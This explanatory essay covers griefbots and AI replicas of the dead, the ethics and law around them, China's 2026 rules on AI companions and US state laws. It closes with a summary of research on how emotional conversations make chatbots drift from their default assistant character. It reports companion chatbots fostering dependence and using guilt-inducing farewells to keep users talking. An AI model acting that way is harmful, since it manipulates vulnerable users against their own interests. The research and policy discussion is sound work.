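In February 2020 the South Korean broadcaster MBC showed *Meeting You*, a documentary in which Jang Ji-sung put on a virtual-reality headset and met a simulation of her daughter Na-yeon. Na-yeon had died in 2016, a week after her diagnosis. *'Meeting You' creator on his controversial show* (Lee, 2020) reports that the production team spent months collecting the family's memories. They scanned a child model who resembled Na-yeon and reproduced her voice using child actors. The team planned the scene in advance, so the simulation could invent much less than a griefbot can. It invited Jang to a table with seaweed soup and the rice cake that Na-yeon had wanted to eat if she recovered.

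Jang was able to say goodbye and, according to the producer, Kim Jong-woo, told the staff that it felt like a nice dream. Kim had an obvious interest in a happy result. The camera also showed Na-yeon's father and three siblings wiping away tears, according to Arab News' *South Korean TV ‘reunites’ mother with dead daughter in virtual reality show*. Critics accused the programme of voyeurism and emotional manipulation. Most of this criticism concerns the broadcast, because Jang could have had the same goodbye in private. She was free to agree to be filmed, but it is less clear that her surviving children were free to refuse.

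Kim tried to add nothing of his own to Na-yeon's story, but another family chose to add to their daughter's. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) reports that the parents of Duoduo, a girl who died at nine, asked the Chinese company Super Brain to recreate her. They can enter imagined schooling, hobbies and milestones, which the system uses to generate a life she never had. The parents know they are inventing it, so nobody is deceiving them. But each addition makes the character less like Duoduo, and could make it harder to remember her as the nine-year-old she was.

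*Forever, in code* (Wu, 2025) reports that Super Brain refused to recreate a Shanghai woman's daughter because the mother was in a fragile state and had attempted suicide.

Joaquin Oliver's parents recreated him for a political purpose. A gunman killed him and 16 other people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents built an avatar from things he had written, said and posted online, and invited the journalist Jim Acosta to interview it in August 2025, on what would have been his 25th birthday. Semafor's *Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of Parkland shooting victim* quotes the avatar as supporting "stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement". Joaquin's father, Manuel, said he was not trying to bring his son back. He enjoyed hearing the voice again, and planned to give the avatar social media accounts and enter it in public debates. TheWrap's *Jim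 Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched* (2025) quotes a critic who called the interview a "grotesque puppet show".

The parents had every right to campaign in their own names and to quote their son, but the avatar presents opinions as his. His parents could have read out anything he had written in support of these laws. Unless he had written something like that, a model composed the opinion and attributed it to him. Viewers knew that he was dead, but they could not tell whether the opinion came from him or the model. In a debate, few opponents would also feel able to argue freely with a murdered teenager. His parents could reply that the shooting had already prevented him from taking part, and that nobody knows better than they do what he would have said. An avatar that read only his own words would avoid much of the problem and still let people hear his voice.

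### Families who hid a death

A woman of about 80 in Shandong, in eastern China, had a heart condition, and her family feared that news of her only son's death in a car accident would kill her. They hired Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain, to imitate him. More than a year after the death, she was having regular video calls with the imitation, which told her that her son was working in another province.

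Yan's *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum* describes an AI creation able to chat with the mother. But according to CGTN, Zhang played the son himself on the calls, using software to replace his own face and voice with the son's, so the mother was talking to a person rather than a language model. CGTN also reports that Zhang's video about the case dates from July 2023, although the story spread again in April 2026, and that the mother has since died.

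In a similar case, a man called Yang paid just over 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for three calls in which Zhang played Yang's dead uncle for Yang's 90-year-old grandmother. Yang told Zhang to keep the conversation brief so she would not become suspicious, according to Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI*. Sixth Tone's *AI 'Ghostbots' Update China's Relationship With the Dead* (2025) describes a man called Sun who used an AI version of his father's voice to phone his 91-year-old grandmother, who went on believing that her son was receiving treatment in Beijing.

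Zhang calls the Shandong simulation a "well-intentioned lie" in The Vibes' *Grieving Chinese woman finds comfort in AI avatar of late father* (2026). Families told such lies before AI, and The Week's *Why deepfakes of dead loved ones are big business in China* describes it as fairly common for Chinese families to keep distressing news from old relatives. A family that already says the son is too busy to visit may see a video call as a kinder version of the same lie. They also have a serious reason to delay the truth if it might kill his mother.

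But the lie prevented the Shandong mother from mourning her son or visiting his grave. She asked repeatedly when he would come home, and may have spent her last years wondering why he never did. Whenever his absence might have made her suspicious, the calls gave her false evidence that he was alive. The family could not easily stop, because once the simulated son promises to come home, someone has to keep inventing reasons for the delay.

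The evidence that the calls helped is weak. It comes from the relatives who arranged them or from the man they paid, and nobody could ask the women without revealing the deception. City News Service repeats Zhang's account of a grandmother who regained the will to carry on, but nobody can know how she would have coped if her family had told her the truth and supported her.

The mother's earlier wishes should carry the most weight. Some people would want their children to protect them from such news, while others would be furious. A family can ask about this years in advance, without mentioning AI. If nobody asked, a short delay until a doctor can be present is much easier to justify than years of impersonation. Severe dementia may be an exception, because a mother who forgets each explanation would repeatedly experience her son's death as new. Even then, her family could talk about her son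 or change the subject without having someone impersonate him.

The dead son might have approved, since he probably wanted to spare his mother pain, but he might also have hated being remembered as the son who stayed away.

### Whether a dead person can be wronged

An argument usually traced to Epicurus is that death ends all of a person's interests. On this view, Jennifer Crecente no longer exists, so nothing on Character.AI can make her life worse. If this is right, only the living can be wronged, and making a chatbot of someone with no surviving friends or family would wrong nobody.

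The philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued in 1984 that when an act harms the dead, the victim is the person who was once alive. People want things that go beyond their own experience. If a woman asks her brother to burn her diaries and he publishes them after her funeral, he defeats her wish, although she never finds out. Feinberg and Pitcher held that an act today can harm someone who died years ago without changing the past, because it makes it true that the person's wish was always going to fail.

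This reply explains why people generally respect wills, and it fits the Crecente case fairly well. Jennifer could not have had a view about chatbots in 2006, but like most people she presumably did not want strangers to speak in her name. The reply gives less reason to object to a private griefbot of a grandmother who shared everything with her granddaughter and would have been delighted to help.

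Other writers appeal to dignity. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, discuss a proposal by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who compare the data someone leaves behind to a corpse. Museums must treat human remains with respect even when no relative survives, and Öhman and Floridi think companies likewise should not use a dead person's data solely to make money. Critics find dignity too vague to settle disputes, but it helps explain what is wrong with using a simulation of a dead grandmother to advertise takeaway food, even if she left no instructions and her family does not mind.

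A seven-year-old cannot understand the question of whether she wants a griefbot made of her, so she cannot consent in advance as an adult can. Parents make most decisions for a living child to protect her welfare. After she dies there is no welfare left to protect, so this cannot be the basis of their authority to recreate her. That authority is better compared to their role in funerals and family photographs, where people trust parents to look after a child's memory.

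Parents have more freedom to recreate a small child than a teenager. Na-yeon had few settled opinions or secrets that a simulation could misrepresent or reveal. A 17-year-old may have private messages he never meant his parents to read, and political views that differ from theirs. Parents who use his messages to build a griefbot should think about what he kept from them while he was alive.

Relatives may also disagree with one another. Super Brain asks customers for a death certificate and proof of kinship, but these do not show that the rest of the family agrees. Giving every relative a veto over private use would let one brother decide how his sister grieves. But if the simulation is public, the brother may come across it without wanting to, and it affects how everyone remembers the dead person. A reasonable rule would let a close relative use a griefbot privately unless the dead person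 had objected, but would allow publication only if the person had agreed to it before dying. This would rule out Oliver's avatar and most public recreations of dead children, which seems right because nobody can know what the children would have wanted.

### The Cambridge proposals

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who work at the University of Cambridge, distinguish three roles. The data donor is the person whom the griefbot imitates, the data recipient holds the material needed to make it, and the service interactant talks to it. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a granddaughter builds a griefbot from her own old messages. They explore the conflicts through three fictional products:

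- **MaNana** lets Bianca simulate her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were well known. After a free trial, the simulated Laura starts recommending a food delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the griefbot.
- **Paren't** simulates Anna for her eight-year-old son, Sam. Anna trained it herself before she died. When Sam speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him, and later it describes a meeting in person that can never happen.
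- **Stay** contacts the adult children of Henry, who secretly made his own griefbot in palliative care. His daughter is comforted at first and then exhausted, while his son ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders. The company refuses to switch it off because Henry paid for 20 years.

The scenarios are not evidence of how often such things happen, but Henry's shows why the dead person's agreement isn't enough, since he agreed to everything. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose mutual consent, in which both the donor and the person who will talk to the griefbot must agree before the conversations begin. They also recommend that users be able to stop at any time and that griefbots of people who were not historical public figures stay off social media.

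Their principle is stricter than the procedure they suggest for applying it. They reject a ban on recreating relatives without consent, partly because companies would struggle to verify it. Instead, an app would ask the user questions such as whether the dead person ever spoke about how they wanted to be remembered. Bianca, who wants the griefbot, would be the one answering on Laura's behalf. The questions might make Bianca think, but they would not stop a user who had already decided to go ahead.

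They also want companies to explain the risks and make clear that the user is talking to an AI system. The hidden-death calls could not meet this condition or the requirement of mutual consent, because telling the mother that she was talking to an AI would have ended the deception.

Finally, they would limit griefbots to adults. In the Science News interview *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska named the dying mother's griefbot as the scenario she found most dystopian. Wu reports a very similar real case, in which a woman with terminal cancer commissioned a replica of herself from Super Brain, hoping it would accompany her children after her death. She is the only person in the table above who agreed to her own recreation, but her children did not necessarily agree to receive it. A child may find it very hard to refuse if he thinks that would mean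 rejecting his mother's last gift.

An age limit would deny those children something their mother wanted them to have, but with so little research on bereaved children, recorded messages would be safer. Unlike a replica, which might tell a child that his mother is coming back, recordings contain only what she said. The company could also store the replica until the children are 18 and then let them decide whether to use it.

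Storing the replica would conflict with Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's proposal that companies retire griefbots in a dignified way, both when the person who supplied the data asks and automatically after a long period without use. They mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity as a model. Under such a rule, the company would delete the replica long before a six-year-old was old enough to choose. The inactivity period should start only when the intended user is an adult, and the company should warn the family before it deletes anything. Some families might want a small ceremony to mark the deletion, while others would prefer to press a button.

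### What people want for their own replicas

Most research covers mourners' views on griefbots of other people. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *“AI Afterlife” as Digital Legacy*, asked 18 people in China what they would want for themselves. The participants ranged in age from their twenties to their seventies. Many had lost someone or come close to death, but none had made a replica.

Participants' wishes for their replicas varied widely, according to Wu's summary of the study. Some older people wanted to look as they had in their prime. Others preferred to look as they would shortly before death, so their families would feel they were still present. One mother chose the period before her child left for college. Some did not want the replica to learn anything new, because they wanted to keep control of it. Others worried that a poor imitation would hurt their families or delay their recovery.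 Some who were influenced by beliefs about reincarnation thought people should not seek a digital form after death.

The study had only eighteen participants, recruited largely through personal contacts and social media groups, so it cannot show how common any of these views is. But the views varied enough to make it risky for relatives to guess what someone would have wanted. A woman might happily leave a replica for her husband but be horrified by the idea of it learning for ten years after her death. Someone who writes instructions should therefore say whether a replica may exist, who may use it, whether it may change and when it should end.

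### What the law gives the dead and their families

In many countries, the law protects the dead much less than the living. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover dead people, though member states may add their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their data. British data protection law also covers only the living. Brianna Ghey's mother could therefore rely on it against a chatbot of herself, but not on her daughter's behalf. Messages often contain information about both people in a conversation, so a living friend may have some rights over messages used to imitate a dead one.

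In the United States, defamation and privacy law generally protects only the living. Some states also recognise a right of publicity, which controls the commercial use of a person's name or likeness, and let heirs inherit it. Texas, where Jennifer Crecente died, protects this right for 50 years after death, but only if the person's identity had commercial value at death or gained it later. This test suits the family of a famous singer, but the father of an unknown schoolgirl would have to argue that her identity had commercial value, which has little to do with the harm the chatbot did to him.

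Chinese families have stronger rights. Under the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over violations of the person's name, image, reputation or privacy. Close relatives can also ask a company to delete the person's data in some cases. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines against making recognisable digital replicas of others without their consent, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). It is less clear how courts will apply the consent requirement to someone who has already died.

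China's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" in April 2026. According to CGTN, they would forbid services from infringing a dead person's privacy without the relatives' knowledge and require clear labels on AI-generated content. Rights that depend on relatives would have done little to help the mother in Shandong. As a parent, she was one of the few people who could have sued over the use of her son's face, but she didn't know he was dead.

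## China's ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors, and the American state laws

Since 15 July 2026, companies in China may not offer a simulated mother, brother or girlfriend to anyone under 18, even if the child's parents agree. The ban is part of the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and four other government bodies issued in April. Several American states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, but these mostly cover disclosure, self-harm and sexual content and contain little about the role a chatbot plays.

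### What the Chinese measures require

The measures cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public "continuous emotional interaction", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and tools for education or research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The measures would cover Ruth, the retired baker, because her app gives her a personality and saves notes that let the relationship continue. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that long-term memory and role settings make users feel they are talking to a real person.

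Article 14 bans "virtual intimate relationships such as virtual relatives or virtual companions" for minors. The Chinese word translated as "companions" normally means a spouse or romantic partner, so a friend persona is probably still legal, although the regulator could object because "such as" leaves the list open. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Companies must also provide a mode for minors with time limits, and let parents block particular characters and restrict spending.

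The ban applies however innocent the conversation is. If a 14-year-old in China asked a companion app for an older brother, the app would have to refuse, even if the brother would only help with her homework and ask about her day. The ban also seems to cover replicas of dead parents, so Super Brain could probably no longer provide the replica commissioned by the woman with terminal cancer to her children before they turned 18.

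Other duties protect users of every age:

- Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and repeat this prominently if someone shows signs of dependence.
- After two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user how long the session has lasted.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not keep the conversation going. This would rule out many of the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.
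- If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Companies may not pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.

A company must assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial regulator when it launches the service, changes it substantially, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so before listing an app. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* adds that separate rules from March 2026 already required ethics reviews of AI work that may pose ethical risks, and expert review of some high-risk work that affects people's emotions or behaviour.

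Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and can fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Such a fine would be trivial for ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao, so the power to close a service is a much greater threat.

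### From the draft to the final version

The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January, according to its consultation notice. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft might cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots, depending on how officials interpret "emotional interaction". Much had changed by April, as a comparison with the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* shows.

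| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Only those with continuous emotional interaction |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Banned | No ban, but companies must give prominent safety warnings |
| Virtual relatives and partners for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| User who talks of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | The company takes "necessary intervention measures" |
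| Deleting a minor's chats | Guardians may request it | No such right for guardians |
| Fines | None in the draft itself | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft would have banned services that simulate relatives of elderly users "or persons with specific relationships to them". One argument for this ban is that old people form attachments easily. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, says in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that children and older adults are more prone to this attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. Someone who trusts a simulated son may also follow bad advice about money or medicine. A family can keep up the deception for a long time, as with the mother in Shandong who thought for more than a year that her dead son was calling her.

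But the draft would also have stopped a lucid widow from choosing a griefbot of her husband. On a broad reading, it would have banned invented grandchildren too, such as South Korea's Hyodol doll. Many old people could want such company. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China has 323 million people aged 60 and over, more than half of them "empty-nest" elderly. CGTN reports that when the regulator announced the final version, one of its officials acknowledged the benefits of AI in elderly care.

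Not everyone who lives alone wants a simulated relative. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to a smart speaker every day, asking about the weather and what to wear. She also asks her phone's assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. A ban on simulated relatives would not have affected her, but she may not have wanted the kind of company a bereaved widow wants.

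The regulator was right to drop the ban, because age is a poor measure of whether someone can understand what a simulation is. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social-science journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final measures for classifying vulnerable users too crudely and propose taking their mental state into account. Such a rule could protect a 58-year-old man with dementia while leaving a healthy 80-year-old woman free to choose. Companies would need to identify users with dementia. Guessing from private conversations would be intrusive, but a relative or care home could tell the company when setting up the service.

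The final measures still require companies to tell elderly users that they are talking to an AI system. A family could no longer legally buy an AI service that hides this from a grandmother. But the measures might not cover the Shandong calls, because a person, not an AI system, was talking to the mother.

### The companies that withdrew and the users who lost personas

The measures do not ban adults from having virtual partners or relatives, but China's largest chatbot companies still removed the feature that let users make their own personas. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that Doubao users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before permanent deletion. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in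 March and Qwen about 166 million, but these totals include everyone who used the apps for ordinary tasks.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the withdrawals in 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report. The platforms had too many user-made characters to check each one, and a character made for practical tasks could become a companion over time, so closing the whole feature was safer. Personas were also a minor part of these companies' business, according to industry insiders in 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), a China News Weekly feature. Small companion apps had little else to sell, so they had more reason to stay and adapt.

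One woman told the magazine that her boyfriend had died in a car accident at the end of June. She used Doubao to clone his voice and entered his personality, family history and their shared memories, hoping that the simulation would help her recover. Four days after she finished it, she learned that Doubao was closing the feature, and felt as if she had "lost him again". This is the "second death" that Morris and Brubaker warned of. She had used the simulation for only a few days, so her account is weak evidence of whether it would have helped her grieve.

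Another user had confided in a character from a television drama for a year and a half, and cried when she saw the notice. A third complained that the company had removed everything without distinguishing adults from minors or harmful characters from helpful ones. That complaint is fair, but it is partly about ByteDance's choice, not only the law. The measures require a company to give notice, where possible, before it ends a service. ByteDance's users had ten days, while Replika's users had no warning in 2023. Ten days is still not long to prepare for losing a companion you talk to every morning, and the measures do not require a company to let users take their persona elsewhere.

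The Beijing News report *告别“赛博恋人* (程, 2026) includes a complaint from a self-described minor. The user said an app had restricted, without warning, a persona they had paid to create, and that they could not find customer service. The ban on virtual partners may have required the restriction, but it did not prevent the company from refunding the user.

### Enforcement since July

Local officials acted before the measures took effect. Reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in April and May and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap. Officials in Hangzhou then had one app, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another, MoMood, suspended its service in May. By mid-July, it offered under-18s only English practice and general information about managing emotions.

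Other apps changed less. After 15 July the reporters found that 喵呜小手机 (roughly "Meow Phone") had added identity checks but still hosted sexualised characters. Some of its characters were 16-year-old girls, and one storyline was a romance with the user's younger sister.

On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily (July 2026) reports that the targets of the first stage include AI characters that produce suggestive content, and that the second stage includes checks on how users enter and leave modes for minors. A separate campaign against the misuse of AI also covers harm to minors, and People's Daily Online (2026) reported its second stage in September. Tian Feng, a commentator quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily, says that Shanghai's regulator has removed 14,000 characters, but he does not say how many broke the new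 measures. None of these reports mentions a fine under the new measures.

A month after the measures took effect, Beijing News (August 2026) interviewed a ninth-grade pupil who had used a companion app for two years and nine months. She had three adult accounts, which mostly recommended romantic storylines and had no time limit, and one account for minors, which offered friendship.

Apps in China can ask for a national identity number, which should make age checks easier than in most countries. But a child can register with an adult's number, and Just Security notes that Maoxiang's privacy policy commits only to saying the app "may" require age verification. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers just four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. This complies with the ban but gives a lonely teenager a strong reason to register with her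 mother's phone number. A wider choice of friendly characters who never act as partners or relatives might keep more teenagers in minor mode.

### The American laws

California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law both require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. California requires the disclosure whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York requires companies to repeat the disclosure to all users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

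Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, go further by banning certain manipulative tactics with minors. These include rewards designed to prolong use and messages that make a child feel guilty for abandoning the character.

| Law | Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content | Emotional dependence | Partners and relatives for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2026 | Company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Pornography banned for everyone | Companies may not induce it in users of any age | Both banned |
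| California SB 243, January 2026 | Company must have a protocol | Safeguards against explicit material for known minors | No general ban | Neither banned |
| New York, November 2025 | Company must detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | Not covered | No ban | Neither banned |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Company must have safeguards | Safeguards for minors | Certain manipulative tactics banned with minors | No ban on relatives; Washington restricts imitation of a romance |

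Washington's law comes closest to the Chinese ban because its list of manipulative tactics includes imitating a romantic partnership. A company could therefore face legal trouble for providing a simulated girlfriend to a 15-year-old. A simulated mother would cause such trouble only if it used another listed tactic, such as pleading with the child to stay.

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom argued that such broad restrictions could unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. His concern was reasonable, because a developer can hardly prove through testing that a chatbot will never give a harmful reply.

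China also requires assessments before launch, whereas the American states mostly rely on lawsuits and penalties after a product is in use. An assessment can catch a dangerous design before it hurts anyone, but it also gives the state a great deal of control over which AI systems people may talk to.

The Federal Trade Commission issued orders to seven companies in September 2025 as part of a study, and it may use what it learns in later cases. Just Security reports that nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, settlement or enforcement action.

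U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The bill would go further than China's ban on virtual partners and relatives because it also covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship. In August 2026, state laws were still the main regulation of companion chatbots. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

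### Whether the law should regulate dependence

Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk of its own, for adults as well as children. A product can harm people by taking up their evenings and displacing their friendships, even if it never mentions self-harm and constantly tells them it is a machine. Character.AI's message filters could not detect this kind of harm.

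A law limited to minors does not protect adults, who can also become dependent. In China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing, describes feeling anxious whenever she could not reach her chatbot. She eventually went back to counselling. The article also mentions a lawsuit by a Florida man's father alleging that Google's Gemini deepened the man's attachment to a virtual wife and contributed to his death.

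It is unclear how common this is. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. That is worrying, but the survey, like Gallup's, can't show whether AI was the cause.

Zhang says there are no numerical standards for deciding when an AI system has induced addiction or when a user's distress requires intervention. Liu Wei, who directs a human–computer interaction laboratory in Beijing, suggested some warning signs to China News Weekly: the character demands exclusivity, disparages real relationships or agrees with every negative thought, or the user spends very long periods immersed.

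Time spent with AI is the least reliable of these signs. Zhang Dian, a doctoral student interviewed by China Daily, happily spends more than ten hours a day with AI, but he uses it for study as well as comfort. The other signs are better because a regulator can test for them. An inspector can pose as a user, say goodnight and see whether the character tries to make her feel guilty. She can't easily determine whether a company has "harmed users' real interpersonal relationships", which the Chinese measures also forbid.

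Listing particular tactics, as Oregon and Washington do, is therefore better than a general ban on inducing dependence, and the two states could extend their rules to cover adults. Such rules would not protect people who become dependent on a kind, honest character that uses none of the tactics. For adults, that gap is acceptable in exchange for a rule companies can understand, particularly since the vaguer Chinese rule was part of the reason Doubao and Qwen removed harmless personas along with harmful ones.

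Strict age checks would make a ban for minors more effective, but they link users' legal identities to some of their most private conversations. China's measures also require companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user seems suicidal. This could save a child's life, but it could also alert a parent whose abuse the child was describing. The company should therefore be able to contact another trusted adult or a child-protection service instead.

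The draft created another conflict between minors and their parents by letting guardians demand that an app delete a child's chats. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old whose parents demand the deletion of years of chats with the only companion he confides in. The final measures leave out that right, though parents can still block the character.

Article 8 forbids companies to induce dependence. It also forbids content that promotes "historical nihilism" or conflicts with "core socialist values", so companions in China have to avoid political subjects. American legislators could adopt the rule on dependence without the censorship, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence of harm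 was weak. Companies would probably cite that case against a ban on virtual relatives for minors. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is artificial is easier to defend, which may help explain why states have relied on it so heavily.

**Lost benefits.** Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. The woman who confided in the television character had told people about her problems, and they had called her melodramatic. She said feeling accepted by the character made her less sensitive about her real relationships. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. Advice can feel helpful without being good, but a government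 that takes it away should make sure teenagers have someone else to ask.

These benefits matter less to China's ban for minors because teenagers can still legally have a friendly character. This is also a weakness in the ban, since none of the evidence shows that a simulated brother creates more dependence than a simulated best friend who is available every night. A ban on family and romantic roles is easy for companies to understand and for inspectors to check, but a company could comply by changing only "brother" to "friend" in the system prompt.

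## How a conversation pulls a model away from its default character

China's ban and the American state laws apply to products that companies design and sell. But a model can begin to act as someone's devoted partner without anyone assigning it that role, because it can drift away from its default character, the helpful assistant, during a conversation. This persona drift matters to anyone who confides in a general chatbot, because the character that replaces the assistant may be less cautious.

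*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but the study did not include Anthropic's model, Claude.

### Activations and the Assistant Axis

As a model writes, it processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. The model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations depend on the text, so they can reflect both the subject and the character the model is playing. Researchers can treat the activations for one token at one layer as a point in space, then average several points or measure the distance between them.

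Lu and colleagues used this to find a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters:

1. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under all five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded those that did not play it.
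4. For each role, they averaged the activations across the remaining responses, keeping fully and partly played versions separate.
5. They also averaged the activations when the model answered the questions as itself.
6. They subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from this default average. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The arithmetic is the same with two numbers as with thousands. If the default average is (6, 2) and the average of the played roles is (2, 5), subtracting the second from the first gives (4, −3). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives the axis (0.8, −0.6). A response's score on the axis is 0.8 times its first number minus 0.6 times its second. The default assistant scores 3.6 and the average role scores −1.4, so a reply that scores 1 is about halfway between them.

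The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labeling which ones resembled an assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and reviewers, with the default assistant near the evaluator end. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, which suggests that resemblance to the assistant is a major way these models distinguish characters.

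Changing the activations also changed the character. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

But one direction cannot capture everything about a character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and uses it only as a measuring scale. It also reports that internal features linked to storytelling move a model between acting as the assistant and role-playing. A model may therefore play a character partly by the same means it uses to write a story, which fits the role-play view described earlier.

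### Where partners and relatives lie

The tables in *The Assistant Axis*, including those in its appendix, list only the most extreme roles, and none is a child, parent or spouse. One list for Gemma includes "romantic" among the five roles least like the assistant. It appears beside "bohemian", "bard" and "prophet", so it probably means a dreamy temperament, not a lover. The appendix gives the same list for the version of Gemma without assistant training, and the trained version's list does not include "romantic", so the entry is weak evidence about the model people talk to.

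"Caregiver" and "teenager" appear only at the extremes of other directions. In Qwen, for example, "caregiver" is at the empathetic end of a direction with hackers and spies at the opposite end. Its position on that direction does not show how close the caregiver role is to the default assistant.

A simulated wife or grandmother is probably some distance from the assistant character, because she needs an invented human life. In one of the study's conversations, Qwen's score fell when a user asked about its character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. But a grandmother who mostly gives practical advice might stay quite close to the assistant. The researchers published their code, so anyone with enough computing power could add Ruth as a 276th role to test this.

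### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues gave the three models no persona and had another language model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support similar to therapy, and philosophical discussion of AI. They then repeated the experiment with two other models playing the user.

All three models stayed close to the default assistant during coding and mostly did so during writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. Emotional and philosophical conversations moved the models much further away. Questions about AI's inner life moved Llama further than emotional disclosures did.

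The researchers also found that the least assistant-like replies came after users disclosed a vulnerability (one described their hands shaking during a pottery class), pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a specific voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions led to more assistant-like replies.

The user's latest message mattered most to where a model's next reply fell on the axis, although the word "drift" suggests that the model moves a little further with every turn. The message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A request for a shortbread recipe might therefore bring a model back to its default character quickly. In an intimate conversation, though, a warm reply encourages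 the user to write a more personal message, which makes the next reply less like the assistant's.

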